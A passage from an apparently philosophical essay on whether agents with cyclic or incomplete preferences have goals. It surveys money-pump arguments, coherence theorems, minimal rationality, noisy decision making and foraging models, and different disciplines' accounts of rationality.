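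Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises how Sutton, an AI researcher, applied the idea to intelligence. Sutton started from AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. This raised the question of whether a thermostat has a goal, and Sutton answered that a system has one when an observer finds it useful to think of it that way. Goals are then partly relative to the observer. A guest may find it useful to think that the thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, while an engineer who knows the mechanism may not.

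Yudkowsky's version of the test depends less on what is convenient for the observer. He asks whether ascribing goals to a system gives a shorter description of its behaviour than we could give without them. This lets us estimate roughly how inconsistent choices can be before a ranking no longer shortens the description. In another invented example, a man chooses between ten meals, two at a time, and always makes the same choice from the same pair. There are 45 pairs, so listing his choices takes 45 bits, one for each pair.

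If his choices fit a ranking perfectly, we can state the ranking instead. Ten meals have 3,628,800 possible orders, so specifying one takes log₂(3,628,800), or 21.8 bits. Stating how many pairs break the ranking, from 0 to 45, takes another 5.5 bits. The total is 27.3 bits, well below the 45 needed to list his choices. Now suppose his top three meals form a cycle. The best ranking then gets one pair wrong, and identifying that pair takes another 5.5 bits, which raises the total to 32.8, still well below 45. With four exceptions the total is 44.5 bits, and with five it is 47.5, so listing his choices is then shorter.

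With more options, a ranking can have far more exceptions and still be useful. For 100 meals there are 4,950 pairs, and the same calculation shows that a ranking still shortens the description even when 1,500 of them contradict it. Despite those exceptions, we would know more about the man with the ranking than without it. The exact figures depend on the code we use, and real choices also vary at random. But cycles make a ranking less useful only gradually, so it can still be useful when there are a few.

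A short description isn't enough by itself to show that a system has goals. "It twitches" is a very short description of Shah's robot, and it mentions no goals. A description in terms of goals therefore has to be compared with the best description that leaves them out. Laurent Orseau and colleagues make this comparison formally in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They describe a system either as a device, by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, or as an agent, by what it is optimising, and use Bayes' rule to calculate from its behaviour which it is more likely to be. The prisoner could be classed as either if we saw only the rotation in the table, since "food, water, book, repeat" is short too. He looks like an agent once we see him choose water because someone fed him early.

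### How much consistency goals require

Davidson thought that we can't ascribe beliefs and desires to anyone without finding them largely consistent. Suppose a man drinks from a glass. He may want water and believe that the glass contains it, or he may want to die and believe that it contains poison. Many other pairs of beliefs and desires would explain the same action. To choose among them, we look at what else he does and says, and assume that it mostly makes sense together. Without that assumption, any belief could go with any desire, and we could explain nothing.

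This applies to inconsistency as well. Before we can report that the woman's preferences are circular, we have to know that she can tell the flats apart, understands the question, and is trying to answer it truthfully. We can know these things only by finding her consistent in other ways. Davidson therefore allowed that people can be irrational, but only against a background of rationality. His argument doesn't establish how much rationality is needed, and it gives no reason to think that every preference has to be consistent.

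Christopher Cherniak, in *Minimal Rationality* (1986), argued that full consistency is too much to ask of any agent with a finite brain. One way to check a set of beliefs for consistency is to go through every combination of true and false. For 138 logically independent statements, that means 2¹³⁸ combinations, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. A computer that checked each one in the time light takes to cross a proton would need longer than the present age of the universe. Checking preferences for cycles is easier, but still not easy for a person, because a thousand options contain about 166 million sets of three, and any of these might contain a cycle.

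Cherniak concluded that an agent needs only minimal rationality. It must do some of the things that are appropriate given its beliefs and desires, but it need not do all of them. It must also draw some of the inferences that follow from its beliefs and sometimes remove an inconsistency when one arises. An agent that did none of this wouldn't have beliefs and desires at all. The LessWrong sceptic's picture of the mind, in which a slow system occasionally breaks up a loop, fits this standard well.

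Experiments on reasoning make a stricter standard hard to defend. *Rethinking Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet 2012) describes studies in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Of those with no training in statistics, 89 percent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every bank teller who is active in the feminist movement is a bank teller. Among graduate students in decision science at Stanford's business school, 85 percent made the same mistake. Yet these students clearly had beliefs about Linda and were trying to answer the question.

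Stephen Stich used results like these against Davidson and Dennett. Dennett had discussed a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents a glass and gives 11 cents change for a quarter. If we assume that the boy is fully rational, we can't say what he believes when he makes the mistake. Stich thought the boy obviously has beliefs, one of which is wrong. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), he argued that we ascribe beliefs and desires to people because they resemble us, mistakes included. As someone's thinking becomes less like ours, it gets harder to say what they believe or want, but there is no sharp point at which they stop having beliefs and desires.

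He also thought that Cherniak's minimum was too weak to show that humans are rational in any interesting sense. If an agent need only draw some inferences, it could reason badly most of the time and still qualify. This is a serious problem for a philosopher who hopes to prove that humans are rational, but it doesn't affect a reply to Foster, which needs to show only that inconsistent people have goals.

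Stich and Davidson disagree about why we need to find some order in what people do, but on both accounts the woman with the flats has goals. She reads the advertisements, turns up to viewings on time and keeps out of the rain, and we can predict all of this from what she wants. These arguments support requiring a minimum of consistency, but not a complete ranking, let alone the axioms about gambles. An agent could fall below the minimum if nearly all its choices were circular. We might still predict its behaviour from a list of its reactions, but we would have little more reason to call those reactions preferences than to call the robot's twitches preferences.

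## When inconsistent preferences cost an agent, and when they help it

The woman with the flats has goals, but her cyclic preferences might still make her bad at reaching them. The money pump is the usual argument that they would. In 1955, Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published an early version about a man choosing among three university posts. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) retells the story with a corrupt dean.

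The man can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers each rank to the one just below it, because an extra $500 doesn't make up for the lower status. But an extra $1,000 does, so he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. He starts with a contract for the full professorship, and the dean charges $20 for every change.

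| Swap | He gives up | He gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full professorship | Assistant professorship | $20 |
| 2 | Assistant professorship | Associate professorship | $40 |
| 3 | Associate professorship | Full professorship | $60 |

He now has his original contract but $60 less, and the dean can begin again. After 83 rounds he would have paid $4,980, almost a year's salary, for the post he started with.

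In Yudkowsky's version, someone with circular preferences among pizza toppings pays a penny to swap a slice of mushroom pizza for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. She has followed what Yudkowsky calls a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy was strictly better, because she could have refused every swap and kept both the slice and the penny.

### What the pump assumes

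Both victims pay for a swap, don't look ahead, ignore their earlier choices, and meet someone who knows how to exploit them. Without these conditions, the same preferences might cost them nothing.

The man could say that he prefers one post to another but would never pay to change. Gustafsson replies that if he really prefers it, he must prefer it by some margin, so there must be some loss he would accept to get it. The loss could be tiny, and it needn't be money. This is plausible, but a tiny margin also limits how much he can lose. If each swap is worth only a tenth of a cent to him, the dean can't get more than three-tenths of a cent from each round.

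Looking ahead protects him from the standard money pump. Suppose the dean charges $20 for the last swap only, and the man knows all three offers in advance. He knows that if he held the associate professorship, he would pay $20 to go back to the full one. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave him a full professor with $20 less, and he would rather be an assistant professor. So he makes the first swap, to the assistant professorship, and stops. He has paid nothing and prefers his new post to the one he started with.

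Gustafsson accepts that an agent who foresees the offers can avoid this version of the money pump. He also thinks a money pump is fair only if the victim knows the offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more than you need not be irrational.

### A pump for people who look ahead

Gustafsson therefore designed a pump that works on people with foresight. The dean has three offers, and the dealing ends as soon as the man accepts one:

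1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Swap the full professorship for the associate one.
3. Swap the full professorship for the assistant one.

If the man refuses all three offers, he keeps the full professorship and pays nothing. He decides what to do by working backwards from the last offer.

| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Assistant professor | Full professor | Accept |
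| 2 | Associate professor | Assistant professor, because he would accept offer 3 | Accept |
| 1 | Full professor, $20 poorer | Associate professor, because he would accept offer 2 | Accept |

So he pays $20 at once for a post he already has. Gustafsson can raise the price above $1,000,000 with a longer series of offers, as long as the man's preferences don't change when every option improves by a small amount, such as a penny.

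An earlier money pump for people with foresight repeated each offer the victim refused. Its weakness was that it worked only if the victim trusted himself to choose rationally later, even after he had just chosen irrationally. In Gustafsson's version, the victim's first rational choice ends the dealing, so the pump doesn't need this assumption.

A man who didn't look ahead would escape this pump. He would refuse to pay $20 for nothing, refuse the associate professorship because he prefers the full one, and then accept the assistant professorship for free. The dean therefore needs to know whether the man looks ahead, as well as what he prefers.

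The man could also escape by deciding at the start to refuse the first two offers and accept the third, then sticking to that plan. But he would have to refuse the associate professorship at the second offer even though he prefers it to the assistant one. Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, so in his view an earlier plan is no reason to refuse. He also argues that resolute planning has problems of its own once we spell it out in detail. A LessWrong reader complained in *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* that the standard pump's victim treats every choice as his last.

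Finally, the man has to meet the dean. Gustafsson thinks it makes no difference how likely this is, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck. In his view, if a set of preferences would force a person to act irrationally in some possible situation, the preferences are irrational in every situation. He adds that he is not trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful, or that cyclic ones are likely to have bad effects.

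### Preferences with gaps

Money pumps are less effective against people whose preferences are merely incomplete. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) discusses a common claim among AI safety researchers that certain theorems prove any agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. If that were true, any violation of the expected utility axioms, not just cyclic preferences, would leave an agent open to losses.

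Thornley examined the theorems that people cite and found that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies which preferences fit a utility function, but it isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money, but they put no limits on what the person wants. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

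In one of Thornley's examples, a woman chooses between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. She may not prefer either one to the other. If she were indifferent, as she might be between two pots of ten dollar bills, adding a dollar to one option would make her prefer it. But adding a dollar to the egg may not make her prefer the egg, in which case she has a gap in her preferences.

Suppose she starts with the egg and a dollar. An exploiter offers her the album in exchange for both, and then offers her the egg alone in exchange for the album. She has no preference between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar, so she might accept both swaps and lose a dollar for nothing. But her preferences don't require her to accept either. Thornley suggests that she follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than something she has already turned down. Under this rule, once she has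 given up the egg and the dollar for the album, she won't trade the album for the egg alone.

He argues that this rule never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers. Suppose she turns down A in order to choose later between B and C. Because she foresees that choice, she does this only if at least one of B and C is no worse than A. The rule could make her act against her preferences only if it excluded B for being worse than A and left her with C, when C was worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and she would never have turned A down.

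Gustafsson agrees that this pump doesn't force her to lose. But she might lose, and he thinks it is irrational to pay for something you could have kept for free. He also holds that a series of choices can be irrational only if something is wrong with one of the choices or with the person's beliefs or preferences. Since neither swap looks irrational by itself, he would blame the gap in her preferences.

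Thornley and Gustafsson disagree about whether a person may take into account an option she can no longer have. Thornley's rule requires her to remember the egg and the dollar after she has given them up, which Gustafsson's assumption about rational choice rules out. Most people wouldn't find it strange to refuse to buy something back at a loss, so Gustafsson's assumption needs a strong defence.

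Thornley's rule would also protect the professor, but he would have to act against one of his preferences. By the dean's third offer, he has turned down the associate professorship, which he prefers to the assistant professorship. The rule therefore forbids him from taking the assistant professorship, although he prefers it to the post he has. If he foresees this, he refuses all three offers and keeps the full professorship without paying anything.

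One commenter answered Thornley with a small theorem. Suppose we can state how much an agent would pay to move from any situation to any other, and the agent would never pay a positive total to end up where it started. Then its preferences can't be cyclic. The proof adds up the payments around a cycle. If the agent would pay $20 for each of three moves that bring it back to its starting point, the total is $60, which contradicts the assumption. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, and an agent can avoid cycles and still not maximise expected utility. The commenter also acknowledged that the theorem assumes completeness, since it gives the agent a price for every move.

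The same commenter thought Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was odd, because no one who summarises a theorem in English lists every assumption. Another reader of *There are no coherence theorems* said that Thornley needed a more compelling argument against completeness. These criticisms matter for predicting what advanced AI will be like. They matter less for Foster's objection, because her schoolgirls' preferences were cyclic rather than incomplete, and Thornley doesn't dispute that someone could exploit cyclic preferences.

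### Whether losing is a reason to change

Katja Grace has asked why losing money to a money pump should persuade someone to change his preferences. To an onlooker, the professor has lost $60 for nothing. But he paid $20 for each swap because he thought it was worth more than that, so by his own preferences he also made three improvements. Why should he count the loss and ignore the improvements?

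Grace gives the example of someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. The inconsistency can spread to other things, as it did from the woman's flats to her money, until anything can be worth any amount. The person can then judge that more coherent preferences would be better, but can equally well judge that less coherent ones would be.

But Grace's reasoning links comparisons into a chain. We can infer what someone prefers overall from such a chain only if their preferences are transitive, and the professor's are not. He prefers each new post to the last, but it doesn't follow that he prefers being a full professor with $60 less to being a full professor. If someone asked him directly, he would say he wanted the $60. So he has at least one reason not to repeat the trades. That reason doesn't determine which of his three preferences he should give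 up, and he may not need to give up any, because he could just stop dealing with the dean.

Grace also says that slightly incoherent people don't seem to be indifferent between everything, and she has the impression that people become more coherent over time. If she is right, something besides the structure of their preferences is making them more coherent. It might be losing money, or embarrassment when a friend points out that their preferences are circular.

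### What a loss would show about intelligence

Even if Gustafsson's pump succeeds and cyclic preferences are irrational, the professor's reasoning is still excellent. He considers three offers, correctly predicts what he would do at each, and takes the best course available given those predictions. Gustafsson says that the first choice seems rational given the professor's preferences, and that he is arguing against the preferences themselves. The cycle would then be a defect in the professor's ends, and the pump doesn't show that he is bad at choosing means.

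Someone who loses money in the standard pump because he can't predict his own later choices is reasoning badly, and as Thornley notes, we can blame the loss on that reasoning without finding a defect in his preferences. His preferences do contribute, since a short-sighted man with a consistent ranking wouldn't pay to end up where he started. But a man with the victim's cyclic preferences and more foresight would stop after the first swap, so the standard pump is a better test of foresight than of consistency.

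A man who goes round the cycle 83 times without noticing that he keeps signing the same contract is not very intelligent, because he has had plenty of chances to notice. But the professor who has the same cyclic preferences among the three posts and walks away after one round is not being stupid.

How much a cycle costs also depends on the agent's environment. If the professor earns $5,000 a year for thirty years and loses $60 to the dean once, he has lost 0.04 percent of his earnings. If many people around him exploited him as the dean did, he could lose everything. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, the dean's office would be one environment among a vast number, so being exploited there would lower the professor's score but would be little evidence of how he does elsewhere.

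Perceptive people can have cyclic preferences too. Gustafsson describes someone who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in coffee and two, or between two lumps and three, and who takes less sugar whenever there is no difference in taste. But this person can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. They therefore prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. The cycle comes from an ordinary limit of taste and a sensible wish to eat less sugar.

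### Throwing information away to choose more accurately

Some ways of choosing produce cycles because of the same features that make them good. In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) asked why evolution hadn't removed inconsistent choices. They proposed that people compare options one attribute at a time and give less weight to whichever option is weaker on that attribute. For example, a person choosing between holidays in Bali and Berlin compares the weather, and gives Berlin's reasonable weather less weight than they should because Bali's is much better.

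In their model, a person keeps a running total for each option. On each attribute, the stronger value counts in full and the weaker one is multiplied by 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1. If w is 0, both values count in full. An example with invented scores for three job candidates shows how this leads to a cycle.

| Candidate | Intelligence | Motivation | Experience | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
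| A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 |

The candidates are equally good. But if w is 0.5, the weaker score in each comparison counts half. A is weaker than B on intelligence and stronger on the other two, so A's total is 5 + 20 + 30 = 55, and B's is 30 + 5 + 10 = 45. In the same way, B beats C and C beats A, both by 55 to 45. An employer who compares them like this has cyclic preferences.

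This method is useful because the brain makes random errors, both early, when a person misperceives a score, and late, when the running totals drift during the adding. Discounting the weaker scores tends to move the totals further apart, so a late error is less likely to reverse their order. Suppose candidate D scores 30, 20 and 40, totaling 90, and candidate E scores 20, 30 and 30, totaling 80. With full weights, D leads by 10. With the discount, D has 30 + 10 + 40 = 80 and E has 10 + 30 + 15 = 55, so D leads by 25. If a late error adds 15 to E's total, an employer using full weights wrongly picks E, but one who discounts still picks D.

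The discount sometimes leads to the wrong choice. A candidate with scores of 50, 20 and 20 has a higher total than one with 24, 30 and 30, by 90 to 84. But halving the lower score on each attribute makes the second candidate win by 72 to 70. Tsetsos and colleagues ran simulations to find out when the discount helps more than it hurts. Without late errors, choices were most accurate when every score had full weight. With late errors, some discount improved accuracy, and the best discount was larger when those errors were larger. More early errors made the best discount smaller, because winning on many attributes was then a less reliable sign of being the better option.

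Tsetsos and colleagues also tested people. In one experiment, 21 participants compared job candidates whose scores appeared as bars of different heights. Eleven violated weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if someone usually picks A over B and B over C, they don't usually pick C over A. Only three failed a stricter test, which the researchers thought was too conservative for their study. On ordinary trials, where one candidate was better, participants chose correctly between 85 and 98 percent of the time. *Recasting a biologically motivated computational model* (2017) later set out how the model relates to weak stochastic transitivity in a framework where utilities vary at random.

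Across four experiments with 93 people, those with larger late errors also discounted more, as we would expect if the discount compensates for the errors. Tsetsos and colleagues estimated both quantities by fitting the same model to the same choices, which might have created a false correlation. They repeated the procedure on simulated data and found no such correlation. People could also overcome the late errors without any discount if they could amplify both scores enough before adding them. The case for the discount therefore depends on the assumption that limits on the brain's energy and computation prevent this.

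The cycle in these choices is real. The participants all had the same goal throughout, to pick the candidate with the higher average, and no change in hunger or tiredness between comparisons would explain the cycle. Since the three candidates in it were equally good, none of these choices was a mistake, but a dean could still make money from someone who chose this way. An employer who sees each swap as a gain of 10 points might give up 5 points for it, and would lose 15 by going round the cycle once. The same discount that makes her a better judge of candidates also makes it possible to exploit her in this way.

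### Foraging animals that choose in circles

Biologists have had similar ideas about natural selection. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, note that natural selection acts on how well a rule of behaviour promotes reproductive success, so a bad decision can be a side effect of a good rule. In other models, circular choices arise because each choice is the best one available.

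McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, showed that an animal can violate transitivity while gaining food at the highest possible rate. This can happen because an available food item may soon disappear, or a better one may come back. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares the animal to a property developer who renovates one house at a time. Each house takes a different amount of time to renovate, so the best one to buy now depends on what else will be for sale when the work is finished.

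A much simpler case than theirs, with invented numbers, shows how the time it takes to eat an item can produce a cycle. A bird has ten minutes to feed and can eat only one item at a time. Each item disappears unless the bird starts eating it soon enough.

| Item | Disappears after | Takes to eat | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 5 |
| B | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 |
| C | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 8 |

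On each visit it finds two of the three items and has to decide which to eat first.

| Items present | Energy if it starts with the first | Energy if it starts with the second | Best start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 (A, then B) | 4 (B only) | A |
| B and C | 12 (B, then C) | 8 (C only) | B |
| C and A | 8 (C only) | 5 (A only) | C |

When A and B are present, the bird should start with A, because B will still be there when it finishes four minutes later. If it started with B, A would be gone before it finished. For the same reason, it should eat B before C. But it can't eat both A and C in either order, so it should take C, which has more energy. The bird picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, and gets 29 units of energy over the three visits. If it always started with the higher item in a fixed ranking, it could get at most 26 units, by ranking A first, B second and C last.

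This inconsistency disappears when we describe the options fully. The bird is choosing among meals, not single items, and it ranks them without a cycle, from most to least energy: B then C, A then B, C alone, A alone, B alone. We could check this by removing the other item as soon as the bird chooses. It should then prefer C to A and A to B, and nobody could use those preferences as a money pump.

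Changes in hunger can also produce an apparent cycle, as they did for the jailer's prisoner. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* makes the same point about animals. But the bird above could be equally hungry on all three visits. To see that its preferences are not cyclic, an observer has to know what else is available and how long it will last.

The same is true of an earlier model. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (2007) showed that an option can affect an animal's choice even when the animal doesn't take it, because the animal could fall back on it after a run of bad luck. For example, a bird might feed in a rich but unreliable patch if there is a poor but dependable one beside it, where it could go if it found nothing for several hours. Without the dependable patch, the unreliable one might be too dangerous. The bird's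 choice between the unreliable patch and a third patch could then depend on which others are available, even though its tastes haven't changed.

A model in which an odd rule does well doesn't prove that the rule evolved for that reason. Halpern and Seeman (2016), in *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?*, raised this problem for a related model that McNamara, Trimmer and Houston published in 2012. That model was meant to explain state-dependent valuation, in which animals value a food source partly by the state they were in when they used it. Halpern and Seeman found that simpler strategies, suited to an animal with limited computing power, did better in the environment the model described. They argue that anyone who calls state-dependent valuation adaptive has to show that it beats such strategies. For the bird with three items, we can check that the cycle beats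 all six fixed rankings, but we can't list every rule that a real bird might have followed instead.

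## How rationality theorists separate reaching goals from having consistent values

Suppose a surgeon called Helen is the best in her hospital. Her patients rarely have complications, and when an operation goes wrong she notices early and knows what to do. But her preferences about holidays are circular. She would rather spend a week in Crete than in Norway because of the weather, in Norway than in Rome because of the crowds, and in Rome than in Crete because of the museums. She would state all three preferences in one conversation, so she isn't just changing her mind over time.

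Psychologists, economists, biologists and philosophers have all found reasons to distinguish being good at reaching goals from having consistent goals. But they draw the distinction differently, so they disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with Helen.

### Intelligence without rationality

The psychologist Keith Stanovich uses "intelligence" for what IQ tests measure, which he thinks is mainly how efficiently a person processes information. He treats rationality as separate. In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) divide rationality into instrumental rationality, which is acting appropriately given one's goals and beliefs, and epistemic rationality, which is holding beliefs that fit the evidence. They argue that IQ tests measure neither directly.

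Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia", by analogy with dyslexia, for the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. One of the two causes he gives in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought* is that people avoid mental effort. He illustrates this with a puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? More than 80 percent of people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Jack is married and looking at her. Most people can work through both possibilities when told to, so they have the ability but don't use it.

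The other cause is missing knowledge. Suppose a virus infects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely are they to have the virus? The most common answer is 95 percent, but the right answer is about 2 percent, because about 50 healthy people test positive for every infected person who does. A clever person who has never learned to think about probability this way can easily get it wrong.

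Helen's preferences may form a circle because she has never considered all three together, or because she has done so without knowing why anyone would object to a circle.

Stanovich and West's list of instrumental irrationality includes inconsistent preferences caused by the wording of a choice, and giving too much weight to short-term rewards. In *Rationality and the Reflective Mind* (2011), Stanovich explains that psychologists test for inconsistency because they can't easily measure whether someone is maximising utility. A person whose choices satisfy the axioms is choosing as if to maximise expected utility, so psychologists can look for violations of the axioms instead. On this approach, Helen is very intelligent but a little less rational than an equally skilled colleague who can rank her holidays.

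Stanovich and West object to psychologists who define intelligence as adaptive decision making. They call such decision making "the quintessence of rationality" and see no scientific purpose in merging intelligence with rationality. The same objection applies to Legg and Hutter and to Yudkowsky, who define intelligence by how well an agent reaches goals. In Stanovich's terms, the first step of Foster's argument defines something closer to rationality than to intelligence. Her conclusion would then be that humans are not fully rational, and Stanovich would agree.

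Part of this disagreement is about definitions, but the two sides also judge Helen differently. For someone who defines intelligence as instrumental competence, her circular preferences matter only if they make her achieve less, so they don't matter if she picks one of the three places each summer and enjoys it. A psychologist who counts violations of the axioms would count her preferences against her whether or not they had done her any harm.

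Yet Stanovich and West also write that being rational means "acting to achieve one's own life goals using the best means possible". If so, violating an axiom is only a sign that someone may be falling short of her goals, and we need evidence to know how reliable that sign is.

### Coherence and correspondence

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond thought that many disputes about human judgement came from using two different standards: coherence, which is whether a person's beliefs and choices fit each other, and correspondence, which is whether they fit the world, for instance by being accurate or successful. Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, reports Hammond's claim that researchers' conclusions about people's competence depend on which standard they choose.

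Consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching goals. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, consider someone who gives a 99 percent probability to HIV not being the cause of AIDS and 1 percent to its being the cause. These beliefs are coherent. South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar view and didn't introduce a timely treatment programme, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who gives 99.9 percent to HIV being the cause and 1 percent to its not being the cause is incoherent, because the probabilities add up to more than 100 percent, but would have provided the drugs.

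Arkes and colleagues wanted to know whether incoherent preferences harm people. They searched for research on money pumps and transitivity and found 107 articles. None described a person being repeatedly exploited because of circular choices.

They also searched for research on preference reversals, in which a person chooses one option but puts a higher price on another. Suppose a woman prefers lottery ticket A to ticket B but prices A at $3 and B at $5. A dealer can sell her B for $5, swap it for A, and then buy A from her for $3, leaving her $2 poorer and without a ticket. Of 1,036 articles, only four tested whether people lost money this way. In one of them, by Cherry and colleagues, reversals fell from 33 percent of choices to fewer than 5 percent after nine rounds of such trading.

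This is weak evidence that inconsistency is harmless, because few researchers had looked for losses. The people in Cherry's experiment also had a reason to change, because the trades were costing them money. But they noticed the problem and mostly fixed it within a few rounds, so people who start with inconsistent preferences can evidently learn quickly when the inconsistency gets in their way.

Gerd Gigerenzer, who co-wrote that review, judges a decision method by how well it suits the environment in which a person uses it, a standard he calls ecological rationality. One of his examples is a rule called Take-the-Best, which someone might use to guess which of two cities is larger. She starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether she has heard of each city. If she has heard of both or neither, she tries the next clue, perhaps whether each city has a team in the top football league.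 She bases her guess on the first clue on which the cities differ and ignores the rest. The rule can still be accurate if the first few clues are good.

Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, would limit the axioms to "small worlds", in which a person knows every possible state of the world and every consequence. A lottery is a small world, but surgery isn't, because a surgeon can't list in advance everything that might happen. So Gigerenzer would judge Helen's surgery by whether her patients recover, and would object to her circular preferences about holidays only if they caused her trouble.

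Whether a person's choices are coherent doesn't always show whether their way of choosing is. The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who won't take an apple when it is the last one in the basket, but takes one when there are two. He seems to reverse his preference between an apple and nothing, but both times he follows the same rule of leaving the last piece for someone else. Arkes and colleagues conclude that an observer can't judge a choice without knowing the person's values or strategy.

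Gigerenzer still needs some coherence, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* points out that anyone using Take-the-Best has to rank the clues by reliability, and this ranking must be transitive, or she wouldn't know where to start. Arkes and colleagues also accept that coherence is valuable when it serves another goal. If one expert witness presents DNA evidence as frequencies and another presents it as conditional probabilities, jurors in the two trials are likely to reach different verdicts on the same evidence. Courts need consistent wording because they aim to treat defendants equally.

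A person may also have to give up some coherence to be more accurate, as with the employer who judged candidates better by discounting their weaker scores. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that incoherence alone doesn't show that someone is irrational, because they might have been able to avoid it only by making worse judgements. This defence requires evidence that the incoherence improved the person's judgements. There's no sign that it did in Helen's case, although comparing two places on one striking feature does save her time.

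Much of this research concerns beliefs, and its lessons may not apply to preferences. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), for example, studied the consistency and accuracy of people's beliefs about the PSA test for prostate cancer. They found no evidence that inconsistent beliefs led to losses, and suggested that consistency may matter little where rewards depend on accuracy. But while a belief about cancer can be checked against the facts, no fact makes a preference for Crete over Norway correct. We can apply a correspondence standard to preferences only if we name a goal they are supposed to serve.

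### Rationality in three disciplines

When defining rationality, researchers in different fields name different goals, or none. The biologist Alex Kacelnik (2006) noticed that people arguing about whether animals are rational used "rational" in three ways.

Philosophers and psychologists, he said, call a belief or action rational if the individual reached it by appropriate reasoning. They care more about the process than about whether the result is good. A doctor who weighs the evidence carefully and prescribes a drug is rational even if the patient has an allergy nobody could have foreseen.

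Economists judge rationality only by whether someone's choices could come from maximising some utility function. A man who always prefers more whisky to less, even if it damages his liver, can be rational by this standard.

Biologists call an individual rational if its behaviour promotes its fitness, roughly its success in passing on its genes, in circumstances like those its ancestors evolved in. A spider that builds a good web can be rational in this sense without reasoning or knowing what the web is for.

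Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, discuss the finding by Kacelnik and colleagues that the economists' axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour. The foraging bird that took A over B, B over C and C over A shows why they aren't necessary, at least if we describe its choices item by item. They aren't sufficient either, because a moth that always flies toward the brighter of two lights has a complete and transitive ranking of lights but may burn to death following it.

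Each field would judge Helen's case differently. A psychologist who cares about reasoning would ask how she formed her preferences, and might think that she compared the places sensibly two at a time but never considered all three together. An economist would say that no utility function fits her preferences among the three places, however good she is at surgery. A biologist would want to know whether her behaviour affects how many children she and her relatives raise, and probably wouldn't care about her holiday preferences otherwise.

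### Whether coherence matters for its own sake

Some philosophers think Helen has a fault even if her circular preferences never leave her worse off. They distinguish substantive rationality, which is responding correctly to reasons, from structural rationality, which is having attitudes that fit together. In a review of Alex Worsnip's 2021 book *Fitting Things Together*, Way (2022) gives believing what the evidence supports as an example of substantive rationality, and having consistent beliefs as an example of structural rationality.

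A man who believes that he is Napoleon, that Napoleon is dead, and that he himself is alive is irrational in two ways. His first belief is a substantive failure because all the evidence is against it, though the other two are well supported. The three beliefs also can't all be true, and this second failure lies in their combination. Worsnip argues that the two kinds of rationality are independent and that neither reduces to the other.

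Broome gives another reason for keeping them apart. If the fish on your plate is contaminated with salmonella, you have a reason not to eat it, but eating it isn't irrational if you have no way of knowing. Reasons can depend on facts outside your mind, but Broome thinks your rationality depends only on what is in your mind. He therefore treats rationality as a set of requirements on how attitudes fit together, including transitivity. Helen fails to meet a requirement whether or not anyone ever exploits her, unless a fuller description of the holidays removes the circle in her preferences, as it did for the car buyer.

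Worsnip proposes that a set of attitudes is incoherent if part of what it is to hold them is being disposed to give up at least one when you see clearly that you hold them all. This test works well for contradictory beliefs. A woman who realises that she believes both that the shop is open and that it is closed can hardly go on believing both. The result is less certain for preferences. Helen might see that her three preferences form a circle, agree that this is odd, and keep them all. If Temkin is right that the features that matter can change from one comparison to the next, she need not feel any pressure to revise them.

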